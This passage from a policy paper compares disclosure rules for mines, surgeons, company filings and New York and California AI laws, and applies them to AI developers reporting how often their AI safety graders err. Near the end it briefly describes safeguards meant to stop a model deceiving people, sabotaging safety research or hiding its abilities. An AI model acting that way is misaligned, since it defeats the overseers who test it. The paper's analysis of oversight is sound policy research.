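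Mine inspectors might also have become more lenient, knowing that investors would see serious citations. Christensen and colleagues point out that this happened with restaurants, where Jin and Leslie found inspectors more likely to give a score just above a grade boundary once customers would see the grade. If mine inspectors had been downgrading serious citations, the number of minor ones, which companies did not have to disclose, should have risen, but it did not. The fall in injuries is also reassuring, because the law dealt almost entirely with citations and gave companies little extra reason to hide injuries.

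Part of the explanation may be that investors began to notice the safety records. The agency's website got little traffic and listed each mine separately, often under a subsidiary's name, so outsiders could not easily add up a parent company's record. The law required the company to add it up and report it. Share prices fell by an average of 0.41 per cent around the notices of imminent danger orders. Chicago Booth's *Is Dodd-Frank an Instrument of Social Change?* reports that mutual funds reduced their holdings more than twice as much when a company filed such a notice as when the order appeared only on the website. Funds that promise socially responsible investment reacted most strongly.

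The other possible explanation is personal responsibility. Top managers certify the financial reports, so the law in effect made them sign off their company's safety record every quarter. After signing, they can't plausibly claim they didn't know the figures. They may also be ashamed of a bad record, which they can easily compare with other companies' records. Christensen and colleagues measured how investors reacted but not how signing affected managers. The law introduced investor pressure and personal responsibility together, so nobody knows how much of the 11 per cent came from the signature.

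Even so, the study suggests that a fact can have more effect if it also appears in a different document that a senior person has signed. Suppose a developer mentions deep in a long system card that staff read 100 of A's 6,000 transcripts. That figure is public, as mines' citations already were on the agency's website. If the chief executive had to certify it in a short quarterly filing, next to the equivalent figures for the company's other models, more people would probably notice it, including the chief executive. Investors would put less pressure on a developer whose shares are not publicly traded, but its chief executive would still have to sign the filing.

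It also matters what the executive signs. A mining executive certifies a count of citations that federal inspectors issued, whereas an AI executive who certified that model B gives attackers no meaningful help would be endorsing a judgment, perhaps sincerely and with no more evidence than before. The mining result therefore supports a duty to certify facts about the checking, such as how many gradings experts repeated and how many they overturned. It provides little evidence about the value of signing the safety conclusion itself.

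### Surgeons who had a reason to avoid the sickest patients

Publishing results under professionals' names can also make them avoid difficult work. Dranove, Kessler and colleagues (2003), in *Is More Information Better?*, studied report cards that published heart surgery outcomes in New York and Pennsylvania. A surgeon whose patients often die may be careless or may treat sicker patients. Statisticians can adjust for the patients' condition, but unless the adjustment is perfect, a surgeon can improve the published figure by turning away a patient who is likely to die.

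Dranove and colleagues used national data on Medicare patients at risk of heart surgery and found that the report cards helped match patients with suitable hospitals but also led doctors and hospitals to select their patients. Hospitals offered fewer bypass operations to severely ill patients and gave them less effective treatments that the report cards did not cover. Overall, care used more resources and patients, particularly the sicker ones, had worse results. They limit this conclusion to the short run, since surgeons might later use the figures to improve their work. Only two states published report cards, so some other change in heart care there could account for part of the result.

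An AI developer could select its tests in much the same way. If it had to publish how often experts disagreed with A's gradings, it could drop the ambiguous scenarios, where A makes most of its mistakes, and keep those with an obvious answer. The published error rate would fall, but the developer would have worse evidence about model B, because the ambiguous scenarios may be the ones in which B is dangerous. The developer could also settle hard questions in informal staff discussions that the published figure would not cover.

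Some selection would be welcome, just as better matching helped some heart patients. A developer that left the clear cases to A and gave the ambiguous ones to experts would improve both its error rate and its evidence. But readers could not tell from the error rate alone whether a developer had done this or had deleted the ambiguous cases. They would also need a list of the scenarios the developer dropped and a statement of who graded the rest.

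### Conditions under which disclosure changed conduct

Restaurant owners, water utilities and mining companies all appear to have responded to disclosure rules, though the benefit to diners' health is doubtful. Their situations had several features in common.

| Condition | Los Angeles restaurants | Drinking water | Mines |
|---|---|---|---|
| A simple measure | Score out of 100, shown as a letter | Violations of legal standards | Citations for safety violations |
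| Someone other than the discloser has a part in measuring | County inspectors score the kitchen | Weak: utilities take their own samples and report to the state | Federal inspectors issue the citations |
| Frequent results | About two inspections a year | A report every year | At least two inspections a year at surface mines and four underground |
| A standard that applies anyway | Closure after two scores in a row below 60 | Federal limits on contaminants | Fines and, in some cases, closure |
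| Someone who can react | Diners at the door | Voters, though hardly any customers can switch | Investors and journalists |
| A remedy within reach | Keep food at the right temperature | Treat the water better | Fix the hazard, at some cost in output |

AI developers already meet the last of these conditions, because they can pay experts to regrade a sample of runs. The delay from regrading may be costly, but mine owners also lost output when their mines became safer. Meeting the other conditions would require changes to the law or to how developers test their models.

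#### A measure that readers can compare

A hygiene score means the same thing in every restaurant in the county, but AI developers have no agreed way to measure how far to trust an AI system's safety judgments, and each designs its own tests. Regulators or a standards body could create a common test for AI graders by having every developer's grader mark the same transcripts, which experts had already graded. Each developer would then publish its grader's error rate. The transcripts would have to be kept secret and replaced regularly so that developers could not train their graders to pass.

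A single figure would not suit every stage of testing. Leslie warned in a Stanford Graduate School of Business account (2005) against copying the restaurant cards for health insurers, which might change their behaviour to get the best grade even when the criteria were not ideal for them. Developers can at least check an AI grader against experts on each transcript. They have no comparable expert answers for deciding whether ten studies together show that a model is safe, and Bowkis and colleagues consider that decision one of the likeliest places for a serious mistake. A developer could publish its reasoning for such decisions, but readers could not rank it against anyone else's.

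Even a good measure can become less useful with time. When Los Angeles began its programme, 58 per cent of restaurants got an A, and by 2003 the share had reached 83 per cent, according to the Transparency Policy Project. Some of that rise may reflect better kitchens, but diners also learned less from the letter about which restaurant to choose. If every developer reported that people had "reviewed" its AI gradings, readers would similarly struggle to tell developers apart. Reporting an error rate would make it easier to compare them.

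#### Measurement by someone else

Outside inspectors check restaurants and mines, but an AI developer usually chooses its own tests, the AI grader and the sample of runs that its staff recheck. It can therefore influence the results, as a water utility can when it decides where to fill its sample bottles. An outside evaluator could instead draw the sample at random from all the runs, including those the developer had attributed to software faults. The yearly audit in Illinois would be too infrequent for this, because a developer may release several models between audits, so the evaluator would have to draw a sample for each release.

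Independent measurement is expensive. Los Angeles carried out about 75,000 restaurant inspections in 2003. There are far fewer frontier models than restaurants, but an inspector can learn to check a refrigerator's temperature much faster than a biologist can learn to judge whether a model's answer would help someone make a weapon. A regulator would need such specialists on its staff or the money to hire them.

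#### Results that arrive often enough

Disasters are too rare to show which developers are careless. If a careful developer runs a 1 per cent risk of catastrophe with each release and a careless one runs a 4 per cent risk, the careful developer has about a 90 per cent chance of a clean record after ten releases and the careless one about 66 per cent. Most careless developers would therefore look as safe as the careful ones, and a catastrophe would expose the difference only after people had been harmed.

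Grading mistakes are common enough to count. Experts who regrade 500 randomly chosen runs should find about 5 mistakes if the grader errs 1 per cent of the time and about 20 if it errs 4 per cent of the time. In the earlier example, a sample of 500 would have about a 7 per cent chance of missing all 30 of A's mistakes, compared with 60 per cent for a sample of 100.

A law that required such counts would give developers regular results to respond to, as inspections did for mine owners. However, while Christensen and colleagues could check that injuries fell along with citations, there would be too few catastrophes to confirm that a lower grading error rate made them less likely. Near misses, such as attempted misuse that a developer caught only after release, would be a better check if developers had to record them consistently.

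#### A standard that applies whether or not anyone reads

A mining company that disclosed a citation had already broken a rule and might have to pay a fine. Bennear and Olmstead stress that the water reports complemented existing pollution limits and did not replace them. The limits defined a bad result for utilities and made it easy for customers to recognise one. Without a similar limit for AI graders, a reader who learned that A errs 4 per cent of the time would not know whether to be alarmed.

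Legislators could set a limit by requiring a minimum independent check for any safety conclusion that rests on AI gradings, with a larger check where a mistake could be catastrophic. The right minimum would be hard to choose, because a 4 per cent error rate may be harmless in a test of politeness but disastrous in a test of whether a model helps with weapons. But without a minimum, disclosure alone would have to change developers' conduct, which it did not do in any of the three industries.

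#### A reader who can act before the release

A diner can avoid a restaurant with a C grade, and an investor can sell shares on the day of a notice, but few people who read a transparency report on release day can stop the release. A law could require developers to send the facts about their AI graders to a regulator some weeks before release, and let the regulator delay the release if the checks fell below the standard. This would move disclosure part of the way towards licensing and bring the drawbacks of licensing, including delays to safe models.

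The water studies suggest that disclosure may sometimes change conduct without a powerful outside reader, since utilities improved even though most customers could not switch suppliers. But the utilities were reporting on a service they would still be running the following year, and officials already enforced limits on it.

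## Studies of disclosure documents: length, readership, boilerplate and legal cover

The 10-K, the annual report that listed American companies file with the SEC, is probably the most closely studied disclosure document. Anyone can read it free on EDGAR, the SEC's online database. Since the end of 2005, companies have had to include a section on "risk factors", the main things that make their shares risky. Like a system card, a 10-K is a company's own account of itself, and much of it describes uncertain judgments in prose. Researchers can compare what companies wrote with the share prices, lawsuits and bankruptcies that followed.

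### Longer reports with fewer facts per page

Dyer, Lang and Stice-Lawrence (2017), in *The evolution of 10-K textual disclosure*, used software to analyse 75,991 annual reports that 10,452 companies filed between 1996 and 2013. The median report roughly doubled in length.

| Feature | How the researchers counted it | Median report, whole period | Change, 1996 to 2013 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | All words | 37,370 words | 23,000 to nearly 50,000 words |
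| Repetition | Words in sentences that appear again, word for word, in the same report | 6% of the text | 800 to almost 3,300 words |
| Boilerplate | Words in sentences with four-word phrases that were extremely common across all companies that year | 29% of the text | Number of words tripled |
| Carried-over text | Words in sentences with an eight-word phrase from the company's previous report | 67% of the text | Number of words tripled |
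| Specific terms | Names of people, places and organisations, plus times and numbers | 51 per 1,000 words | Fell almost every year |

Estimates of the growth in report length vary. *Lazy Prices* (Cohen, Malloy and Nguyen, 2018) estimates that the average report became about six times as long in the two decades after 1995.

Growth in companies' size or complexity does not explain the trend. Dyer and colleagues found much the same pattern among companies that filed throughout the period, and it remained after they adjusted for size, losses and number of business lines. To find out what the extra words were about, they used a program that sorts text into topics based on which words tend to occur together. Of the 150 topics it found, three accounted for virtually all the growth: asset valuation, internal controls and risk factors. Each expanded sharply in the year a new rule on it took effect.

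The text on those three topics also contained relatively large amounts of boilerplate and few specific facts. Companies for which a new rule mattered less still wrote more, often in especially generic terms. A duty to disclose the use of AI graders could produce the same kind of text. A developer whose staff had graded nearly everything by hand would still have to fill in the section, and copying a rival's wording would be the quickest way to do it.

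Dyer and colleagues take no position on whether the reports got worse. A sentence that repeats last year's may still be true, and an expert can skip it. Counting names and numbers is also a crude measure of usefulness. Miller (2017), in *Discussion of "the evolution of 10-K textual disclosure"*, warns against drawing strong conclusions from any single finding.

### How many people open the document

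Loughran and McDonald (2017), in *The Use of EDGAR Filings by Investors*, counted requests for annual reports in the SEC's server records from 2003 to 2012. Investors requested the average listed company's report only 28.4 times in total immediately after its release. A few popular companies raise that average. For the median company, Advisor Perspectives' *Who Reads Financial Reports* (2018) quotes the researchers' figure of nine requests on the day of filing.

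These counts leave out investors who read the reports through services such as Bloomberg, as Cohen and colleagues point out. Even so, the counts are surprisingly low for documents that people use to decide where to invest.

Software licences are read even less. Bakos, Marotta-Wurgler and Trossen (2014), in *Does Anyone Read the Fine Print*, tracked 48,154 monthly visitors to the websites of 90 software companies to test the theory, discussed earlier, that a few careful buyers can protect the rest. Only one or two in every 1,000 shoppers opened the licence, so few that losing them all would hardly affect a seller's sales. Most of them read no more than a small part.

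Making a document easier to find may not help much. Marotta-Wurgler, in *Does Contract Disclosure Matter*, used similar browsing records and found that displaying a licence more prominently had little effect on how many people read it. Those who read it were just as likely to buy the product when the terms heavily favoured the seller.

System cards have more expert readers than software licences do, and even nine would be enough if one of them could delay the release.

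### Information that readers missed

These documents can still be informative when their wording is generic and few people read them. *The information content of mandatory risk factor disclosures in corporate filings* (2014) reports that companies facing greater risk list more risk factors and give more space to the kinds of risk they face.

Specific wording seems to tell investors more. Hope, Hu and Lu (2016), in *The benefits of specific risk-factor disclosures*, studied 14,865 annual reports from 2006 to 2011. They used software to count the names, places, organisations, sums of money, percentages, dates and times in each risk section, then divided the total by the section's length. On this measure, "Our China business heavily relies on Microsoft for supply" scores higher than a sentence that names neither the region nor the supplier. Accounting students' ratings of a sample of the sections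 broadly agreed with the software's scores.

Share prices moved slightly more, up or down, when a company filed a more specific risk section. An increase of one standard deviation in specificity went with an extra movement of 0.08 percentage points over three days, compared with an average movement of 4 per cent. Hope and colleagues also checked whether the wording companies used in 2006 was related to their price movements between 2001 and 2004, before the SEC required the section. They found no relation, so the result probably isn't just a sign that companies with volatile shares write more specifically.

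In the study, numbers (money, percentages, dates and times) had a clear effect as a group, whereas names did not. This supports asking an AI developer for its grader's error rate and not only the grader's name. However, companies that spent more on research and development wrote less specifically, presumably to keep information from competitors. Frontier developers also spend heavily on research, so they have the same reason to be vague. The effect on prices appeared only among companies with no research and development spending.

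Hope and colleagues also studied how well professional analysts judged risk. Morgan Stanley requires its analysts to give an optimistic, a pessimistic and a middle estimate of a share's value. If an analyst understands the risks, a wider gap between the extremes should predict a final price further from the middle estimate. This held for the fifth of companies with the most specific risk sections, but not for the fifth with the least specific. The sample was small, with 627 observations from one bank, but the result suggests that specific facts can improve an expert's judgment as well as attract attention.

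Investors appear to have missed other information that was in plain view. Cohen and colleagues compared the wording of each company's reports from 1995 to 2014 with that of its earlier ones. Companies that had changed their wording a lot went on to have lower profits and more bankruptcies. Their share prices did not react significantly when the reports came out, but fell over the following months as the bad news emerged in other ways. An investor who bought shares in companies that kept their wording and bet against those that changed it would have beaten the market by up to 7 per cent a year. An investor who looked only at changes in the risk section would have beaten it by more than 22 per cent a year.

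The medical products company Baxter International is their main example. Its report for 2008 mentioned possible "additional charges" related to its Colleague infusion pump, which delivers fluids and drugs to patients. The next report, filed on 23 February 2010, changed this to "substantial additional charges, including significant asset impairments". It also mentioned the Food and Drug Administration 71 per cent more often and the pump almost three times as often. The share price did not react. On 24 April the New York Times reported that the agency was tightening its rules on such pumps, and ten days later it reported that Baxter was recalling the Colleague. The shares fell by more than 20 per cent in the two weeks around the articles.

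An informative disclosure can therefore go unread or unnoticed when people make the decision it bears on, yet become valuable evidence later. An investor who bought Baxter shares in March 2010 got no benefit from the new wording, but a lawyer who compared the two reports in May could show what the company had been worried about in February.

Investors missed these changes even though they had money to gain from spotting them, which is discouraging for any plan that depends on alert readers. A regulator's staff would have less to gain from comparing two system cards line by line. If a developer wrote in one card that experts "review" the AI grader's decisions and in the next that they "may review" them, readers could easily miss the change until an accident led someone to look for it.

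Cohen and colleagues suggest that readers miss changes in a company's wording partly because companies do not print last year's sentences next to this year's. Financial tables normally show earlier years' figures next to the current ones, so a fall in sales is obvious. A law on AI-produced safety evidence could make such changes easier to see by requiring developers to give the same figures for each model in adjoining columns and to mark any change in how they describe their checks.

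### The safe harbour for forecasts

The American rule on company forecasts shows how legal cover works. Shareholders used to sue when a forecast proved wrong, which discouraged managers from publishing any. In 1995 Congress responded with the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act, which created a "safe harbour" from such lawsuits. A company is protected if it accompanies its forecast with "meaningful cautionary statements" that identify important factors that could make the results differ.

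Suppose a company predicts that sales will rise by 10 per cent and warns that it depends on one large customer. If the customer leaves, sales fall and shareholders sue, the company can ask the court to dismiss the claim because it warned them of that specific risk.

*Are Lengthy and Boilerplate Risk Factor Disclosures Inadequate* (2018), a working paper on how judges apply the rule, explains that courts typically dismiss these claims early, without asking what the managers knew. If the warning is inadequate, the court may examine the managers' state of mind, and the company may have to hand over internal documents.

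The early dismissal would be a serious drawback if legislators copied the rule for AI. Investigators would need a developer's internal files to find out whether it had relied too early on an AI grader. Under a similar safe harbour, a warning that AI systems make mistakes could end the case before anyone learned how many transcripts the staff had read. Disclosure would then make it harder to hold developers accountable after the fact, which is otherwise the purpose it seems to suit best.

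Congress tried to prevent abuse by stating, in the report that accompanied the Act, that boilerplate warnings would not qualify. But the Act does not define "meaningful", so judges have to decide. One judge, ruling for the phone maker Motorola, noted that its warnings ran to more than eight pages. Another accepted a company's wording because it was "virtually identical" to language an appeals court had already approved.

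The working paper also analyses 144 lawsuits from 2006 to 2015 in which the judge ruled on whether the warnings were adequate. Judges were less likely to rule against longer and vaguer warnings. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile for length reduced the probability of an unfavourable ruling by 7.6 per cent, and the same move for vagueness reduced it by 13.7 per cent. Judges most often rejected a warning because it had left out an important risk, and a vague warning covers more risks.

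The SEC's reviewers gave companies a similar, though weaker, incentive. In a sample of 200 letters about companies' risk sections, reviewers asked companies to add a risk 57 times and to remove one only 7 times. Their most common complaint was lack of specificity. But companies whose wording closely resembled that of others in their industry were about half a per cent less likely to get a letter.

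These findings are correlations, and the vague warnings may have been better in ways the researchers did not measure. The lawsuit figures also cover only companies that shareholders had already sued. Still, the findings help explain why boilerplate persists even though the SEC discourages it and investors learn more from specific facts.

However, fear of lawsuits does not always produce vague text. Nelson and Pritchard (2016), in *Carrot or Stick*, compared companies at higher and lower risk of being sued, before and after the SEC made risk-factor disclosure compulsory. When disclosure was voluntary, companies could gain safe-harbour protection by publishing warnings. Those at higher risk of being sued listed more risk factors, updated the wording more from year to year and wrote more readably. According to Nelson and Pritchard, their warnings also gave investors more information about how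 risky the company was. Once disclosure became compulsory, the differences in quality narrowed, and the high-risk companies' warnings were no longer more informative than the others'.

The narrowing is consistent with the duty having worked for companies with little fear of lawsuits, which had previously disclosed less. Nelson and Pritchard conclude that for some companies voluntary disclosure is no substitute for a mandate. But the companies with the most to warn about did not become more informative under the mandate. This suggests that a legal duty would draw the most additional information from AI developers that now publish little, and might not improve the reports of those already worried about being sued.

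Legal cover can also lead companies to issue more forecasts. Huang, Shen and Zang (2018), in *The Unintended Benefit of the Risk Factor Mandate of 2005*, argue that the compulsory risk section may count as meaningful cautionary language and so protect a company's forecasts. They compared companies that had already published risk factors with those that started only when they had to. According to a summary by HKUST (2022), where two of the researchers work, the late starters went on to issue more forecasts because their managers saw less risk of a lawsuit.

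More forecasts may be good for investors, which is what Congress intended. It would be more worrying if an AI developer made bolder safety claims because it had published a list of its grader's weaknesses.

Warnings can protect a company even outside court. Furth-Matzkin and Sommers (2019), in *Consumer Psychology and the Problem of Fine Print Fraud*, ran four studies of how people react when they discover that a seller has deceived them. Fine print that buyers had not read when they signed still affected them afterwards, to their disadvantage.

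### A warning about something that has already happened

The safe harbour protects predictions, so it gives a company little help if its warning misleads readers about the present. The Alphabet securities case tested this. In 2018 Google discovered that a flaw in its social network, Google+, had exposed users' private data. Its parent company, Alphabet, then filed quarterly reports stating that there had been no material changes to the risks in its last annual report, which had warned that security failures could harm the business. Shareholders sued after a newspaper revealed the flaw.

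In 2021 a federal appeals court let the claim over those quarterly reports go ahead. It reasoned that a warning that something might happen can mislead investors if it has already happened. The court was deciding only whether the lawsuit could continue, so it assumed that the shareholders' account was true and did not decide whether Alphabet had deceived anyone.

The difference between "could" and "did" would matter just as much in a system card. A developer that has never measured its grader's mistakes can fairly warn that "AI graders may make mistakes", although it should add that it has not looked for them. If its experts have just found ten mistakes, the developer hides that finding by giving only the same warning. A claim such as "model B gives unskilled attackers no meaningful help" is also about the present, so a rule that protected only forecasts would probably not cover it.

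### Two disclosures of the same test

Suppose the company that used model A had asked outside experts to check the grading. It could truthfully describe the same test in either of two ways. Both texts are invented for this example.

The first is boilerplate:

> We evaluate our models using a combination of automated and human methods. Automated methods, including AI systems, may make mistakes, and no evaluation can identify every risk. Our experts review results where appropriate. On the basis of this work, we consider the model suitable for release.

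The second is specific:

> Model A graded 6,000 simulated break-ins at a water utility. It marked 90 as giving an attacker real help and the rest as harmless. Three outside security experts regraded 500 randomly chosen runs (8.3 per cent) without seeing A's grades. In 10 of these (2 per cent), they found real help where A had marked the run as harmless. We considered this error rate acceptable and released model B with no extra limits on questions about industrial control systems.

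The first text would be almost useless to an outside evaluator. It would be true whether experts had checked five runs or five thousand. It includes no test to repeat and no figure to compare with another company's, and it does not connect any AI judgment to a decision.

With the second text, the same evaluator can find a serious error in a few minutes. If A missed real help in 2 per cent of the sample, it probably missed about 120 cases in the full 6,000. It caught at most 90, so it probably missed more than half of the dangerous answers. The company reported its figures honestly but misinterpreted them, since the 2 per cent looks small only because most of the runs were harmless. The true number of missed cases could plausibly be anywhere from about 60 to 220, but even at the low end, A would have missed roughly 40 per cent of the dangerous answers.

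Other readers could also use the second text. A regulator could ask for the ten transcripts and check whether model B still gives those answers. A water company could block its staff from using B near its control systems until someone had checked. A year later, anyone could see whether the grader for the next model had improved.

If an attacker used model B against a water utility, investigators would learn little from the boilerplate except that the company knew AI systems can be wrong. The company could cite that sentence as a warning. The investigators' best reply would be the one Alphabet's shareholders made, but they would first have to discover that the experts had found ten mistakes. With the specific text, they would already know that, and they would know which decision was based on the gradings. They could also compare the published figures with the experts' records to see whether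 the company had told the truth.

Readers of the specific text still have to take the company's word for it until somebody sees those records, and the text does not show whether the three experts were any good. The company's lawyers would probably prefer the first text, especially if judges treated AI warnings as they have treated risk factors. Legislators who wanted the second would have to list what it must contain: the task, the AI system that did it, the share of its output that people checked, the error rate they found and the decision that depended on the result. They would also have to deny legal protection to any disclosure that left one of these out.

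## AI disclosure laws in operation

Some laws already require AI disclosures, though none is as detailed as the list above. New York City requires employers to publish audits of their hiring software. One California law requires developers to describe their training data, and another, SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. All three laws leave companies to decide important questions, such as whether the law covers them or what their own safety promises mean.

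### Hiring software in New York City

Local Law 144 took effect in July 2023. An employer that uses certain software to screen job applicants must have an independent auditor test the software for bias every year. The employer must also post the results on its website and tell applicants about the software. *Null Compliance* (2024) calls the law the first anywhere to require bias audits of commercial algorithms.

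The audits compare how often the software selects people of different sexes and races. If it selects 50 per cent of men and 40 per cent of women, the "impact ratio" is 0.8. American employers treat 0.8 as a rough minimum because a lower figure can lead federal regulators to suspect discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer whose software scores 0.5 has complied once it has published that figure and notified applicants.

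In October and November 2023, 155 Cornell University students searched for these documents as a job applicant might, spending up to 30 minutes on each of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to applicants from 13. Of the 267 employers then advertising jobs in the city, 14 had posted an audit and 12 a notice.

These figures do not show that the other employers broke the law. The city's rules cover software only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or lets it overrule a conclusion reached another way. If two employers used the same program, the rules could cover only one of them, depending on how each described its decisions. An employer with no audit on its website might not use such software, might never have heard of the law, or might have decided that its software fell outside it. It might also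 be waiting for an auditor, have an audit it preferred not to publish, have notified applicants by email, or have posted everything where the students did not look. The researchers call this "null compliance". Outsiders can count the employers that complied but cannot tell how many of the rest broke the law.

An applicant can therefore infer very little from a missing audit. If half of all employers use software that the law covers, and 5 per cent of all employers post an audit, an applicant who finds no audit should lower the estimated chance that the employer uses covered software only from 50 to about 47 per cent. Grossman's apple buyers could draw conclusions from a seller's silence because they knew the seller had apples to count, whereas applicants do not know whether an employer has anything to disclose.

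A duty to disclose AI graders could fail in the same way if it applied only when an AI system "substantially assisted" a safety conclusion. The company that used model A could argue that its three overseers had reached the conclusion and that A's gradings were one consideration among several. If every large developer had to submit a disclosure for every release, even if only to report that no AI system had graded anything, a missing disclosure would be a breach that anyone could see. Missing disclosures would be easier to spot than in hiring, because there are few frontier developers and they are well known.

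#### Audits that employers kept to themselves

Only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. The researchers think it unlikely that nearly all the software produced such even results across groups. In a companion study, people in the auditing business said that many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market fall below 0.8. Several said that clients had paid for audits of software covered by the law and then declined to post them. One employer had taken down a report with ratios below 0.8 before the students began, though it may have stopped using the software.

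Employers had a financial reason to keep a bad audit private. The researchers put the theoretical maximum fine for ignoring the law at $547,500 a year, but applicants or federal regulators could use an audit showing bias to bring a much larger discrimination case. A lawyer might reasonably advise a client to risk the fine. An AI developer that measured a high error rate in its grader would face a similar choice, since victims of a later disaster could use the figure to sue.

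At least one company told the researchers that it had stopped using such software for jobs in New York City in order to comply, though it still used it elsewhere. The law therefore had an effect before the decision, but not clearly a good one. No law requires employers to measure or publish the bias of human recruiters, so nobody can tell whether the company treated applicants more fairly afterwards. A developer could respond to a law on AI graders in a similar way, by giving the work to tired employees whose error rate it did not have to report.

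The study has limits. It mostly covered employers that hire Cornell graduates, the law was only a few months old, and the students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices sent only to applicants. But published audits remained scarce. Gerchick and colleagues (2025) tried to collect every audit public by early November 2024 and found 44 reports.

#### Complaints that did not arrive

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relies mainly on complaints to enforce the law. Its web page, *Automated Employment Decision Tools (AEDT)*, invites people to report an employer that used covered software without the required audit, but an applicant would first have to know that the employer had used it.

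The New York State Comptroller audited the department's enforcement of New York City's AI hiring law from July 2023 to June 2025 and concluded that it was "ineffective". The law firm DLA Piper summarises the findings in *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The auditors made test complaints to the city's hotline, and 75 per cent of the calls never reached the department. One caller was told to complain to the employer, according to Timko and Schmidt in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*, published by a consultancy that advises employers on such audits.

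The department had also reviewed the audits posted by 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems, including doubts about the auditors' independence and the data they used. City officials had an enforcement workbook and could consult the city's technology office, but used neither for these reviews.

The department took its 32 companies from lists of employers that had already published audits, so its review could catch poor audits but not companies that had published none. A regulator that selected AI developers this way would examine only the most forthcoming ones.

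The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had limited resources. It accepted 10 of the 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It refused to investigate why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding breaches without them. *Null Compliance* suggests that the law gives the department no power to look for breaches without a complaint, but the Comptroller concluded that the law allows proactive enforcement.

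The department has since grown more active. In *Don't Try This In New York City* (2026), the law firm WilmerHale describes plans for 71 more staff and a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists who will help build cases. In September 2026 the department reached a $131.5 million settlement with the delivery company DoorDash over claims that it had underpaid workers or paid them late. Those claims rested on rules about how a company must treat its workers, and Local Law 144 contains no such rules.

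In October the department proposed a rule that would prevent companies that broke the city's consumer-protection laws from escaping liability by claiming that their technology caused the violation. This rule may matter more for AI judgment than the audits do, because it would give companies a reason to check an AI system before relying on it, whether or not anyone reads a disclosure. The New York City Council's *Local Law No. 25* (2026) orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

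### Three gaps in training-data laws

In *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy*, Shen, Liu and colleagues (2026) examine laws that make developers describe their training data. Their main examples are California's AB 2013, which requires a public summary of the data, and the European Union's AI Act. They find gaps between lawmakers' aims and the disclosures the laws require, between those requirements and their enforcement, and between disclosure and any change in companies' conduct. All three gaps can also arise when developers disclose safety evidence, though not to the same degree.

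The *specification gap* arises when the facts a law requires developers to disclose cannot serve the law's purpose. AB 2013 requires a developer to state whether its data includes copyrighted material. A novelist who reads "yes" still doesn't know whether the developer used her book. She would need to query the dataset to find out, and no current law requires developers to allow that.

One of Shen and colleagues' examples concerns testing. If a model has seen a test's questions during training, it may pass by remembering the answers, so a high safety score could be misleading even if an AI system had graded every answer correctly. A developer could state that it had removed the questions from its training data, but anyone checking this would need to search the data. Even that might not settle the matter, because developers can miss paraphrases and models can sometimes reproduce a passage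 that never appeared word for word in their training data. No law that Shen and colleagues examine expressly addresses this problem.

This gap applies to safety evidence produced by AI, because the risk assessment summaries required by SB 53 do not have to include an AI grader's error rate.

American food labels, which inspired many proposals for AI disclosure, had a similar enforcement gap. In 1994 the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) sampled products at random and found that 48 per cent had labels with the wrong vitamin A or C content. Federal agencies later stopped random sampling. From 1998 to 2008 the FDA obtained only two court injunctions over misleading labels.

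AB 2013 doesn't name an agency to enforce it. Shen and colleagues expect the state attorney general to enforce it under a general unfair competition law, with penalties of up to $2,500 per violation. They also point out that developers who describe their data truthfully may attract copyright or privacy lawsuits, so developers have the same reason to stay vague as New York employers.

| | New York City Local Law 144 | California AB 2013 | California SB 53 |
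|---|---|---|---|
| Who must disclose | Employers whose software is covered, as they judge it | Developers of generative AI | Frontier developers, with the heaviest duties on those above a revenue threshold |
| What they publish | Bias audit and notice to applicants | Summary of training data | Safety framework and report on each new model |
| Who enforces it | A city department | No agency named | State attorney general |
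| Maximum penalty | $1,500 per violation per day | $2,500 per violation | $1 million per violation |
| Standard for the results | None | None | The developer's own framework |

SB 53 has stronger enforcement than AB 2013, with a designated enforcer and larger penalties. Safety evidence may also be easier to verify than training data. An inspector might have to search much of the text on the internet to confirm that a developer had left something out of its training data, whereas experts could check A's gradings by rereading a few hundred transcripts. They would need access to the transcripts, though, and Shen and colleagues warn that government agencies employ few people with the necessary expertise.

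The *impact gap* remains even if the disclosures are accurate. Shen and colleagues give three reasons: readers may not understand the information, they may have no better product to switch to, and companies may respond in unhelpful ways. When American food companies had to declare sesame, more products listed it, because declaring too much was less risky than declaring too little. AI developers that fear blame might also over-declare.

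If every developer relies on unchecked AI graders, a customer who objects has no better developer to switch to, but a regulator could require all of them to do more checking. Shen and colleagues recommend a common format for disclosures, a single place to file them, an agency with enough resources, and support for journalists, researchers and other intermediaries who can interpret the documents.

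### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The best-documented test of SB 53 came on 5 February 2026, about a month after the law took effect, when OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model that writes and runs computer code. The law requires OpenAI to follow its published safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, which sorts models by how dangerous their abilities are and lists safeguards for each level.

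OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) describes the model as the first that OpenAI would treat as having "High" ability in cybersecurity, "activating the associated safeguards". High means that a model removes an existing obstacle to large-scale cyberattacks, for example by carrying out a whole attack on a reasonably well-defended target. OpenAI chose this classification as a precaution, without claiming to know that the model could do this. It could not rule out the possibility because the model had passed the thresholds on all three of OpenAI's cybersecurity tests, which no earlier model had done.

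The dispute was over which safeguards this classification required. Nolan (2026), in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, reports for Fortune that the framework calls for special safeguards against misalignment in models with high cybersecurity risk. These are meant to stop a model from deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do. The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies' promises, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing the model without them.

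OpenAI said it was confident it had complied. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said the Midas Project had misread it. OpenAI interpreted the framework as requiring the extra safeguards only for models that combined High cybersecurity ability with long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It had explained this reading in the system card when it released the model.

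OpenAI also said that GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown long-range autonomy. It based this on "proxy evaluations", which measure something easier to test that should indicate the ability, and on the judgment of its own experts, including its Safety Advisory Group. It acknowledged that it had no definitive test of long-range autonomy and was still developing better tests.

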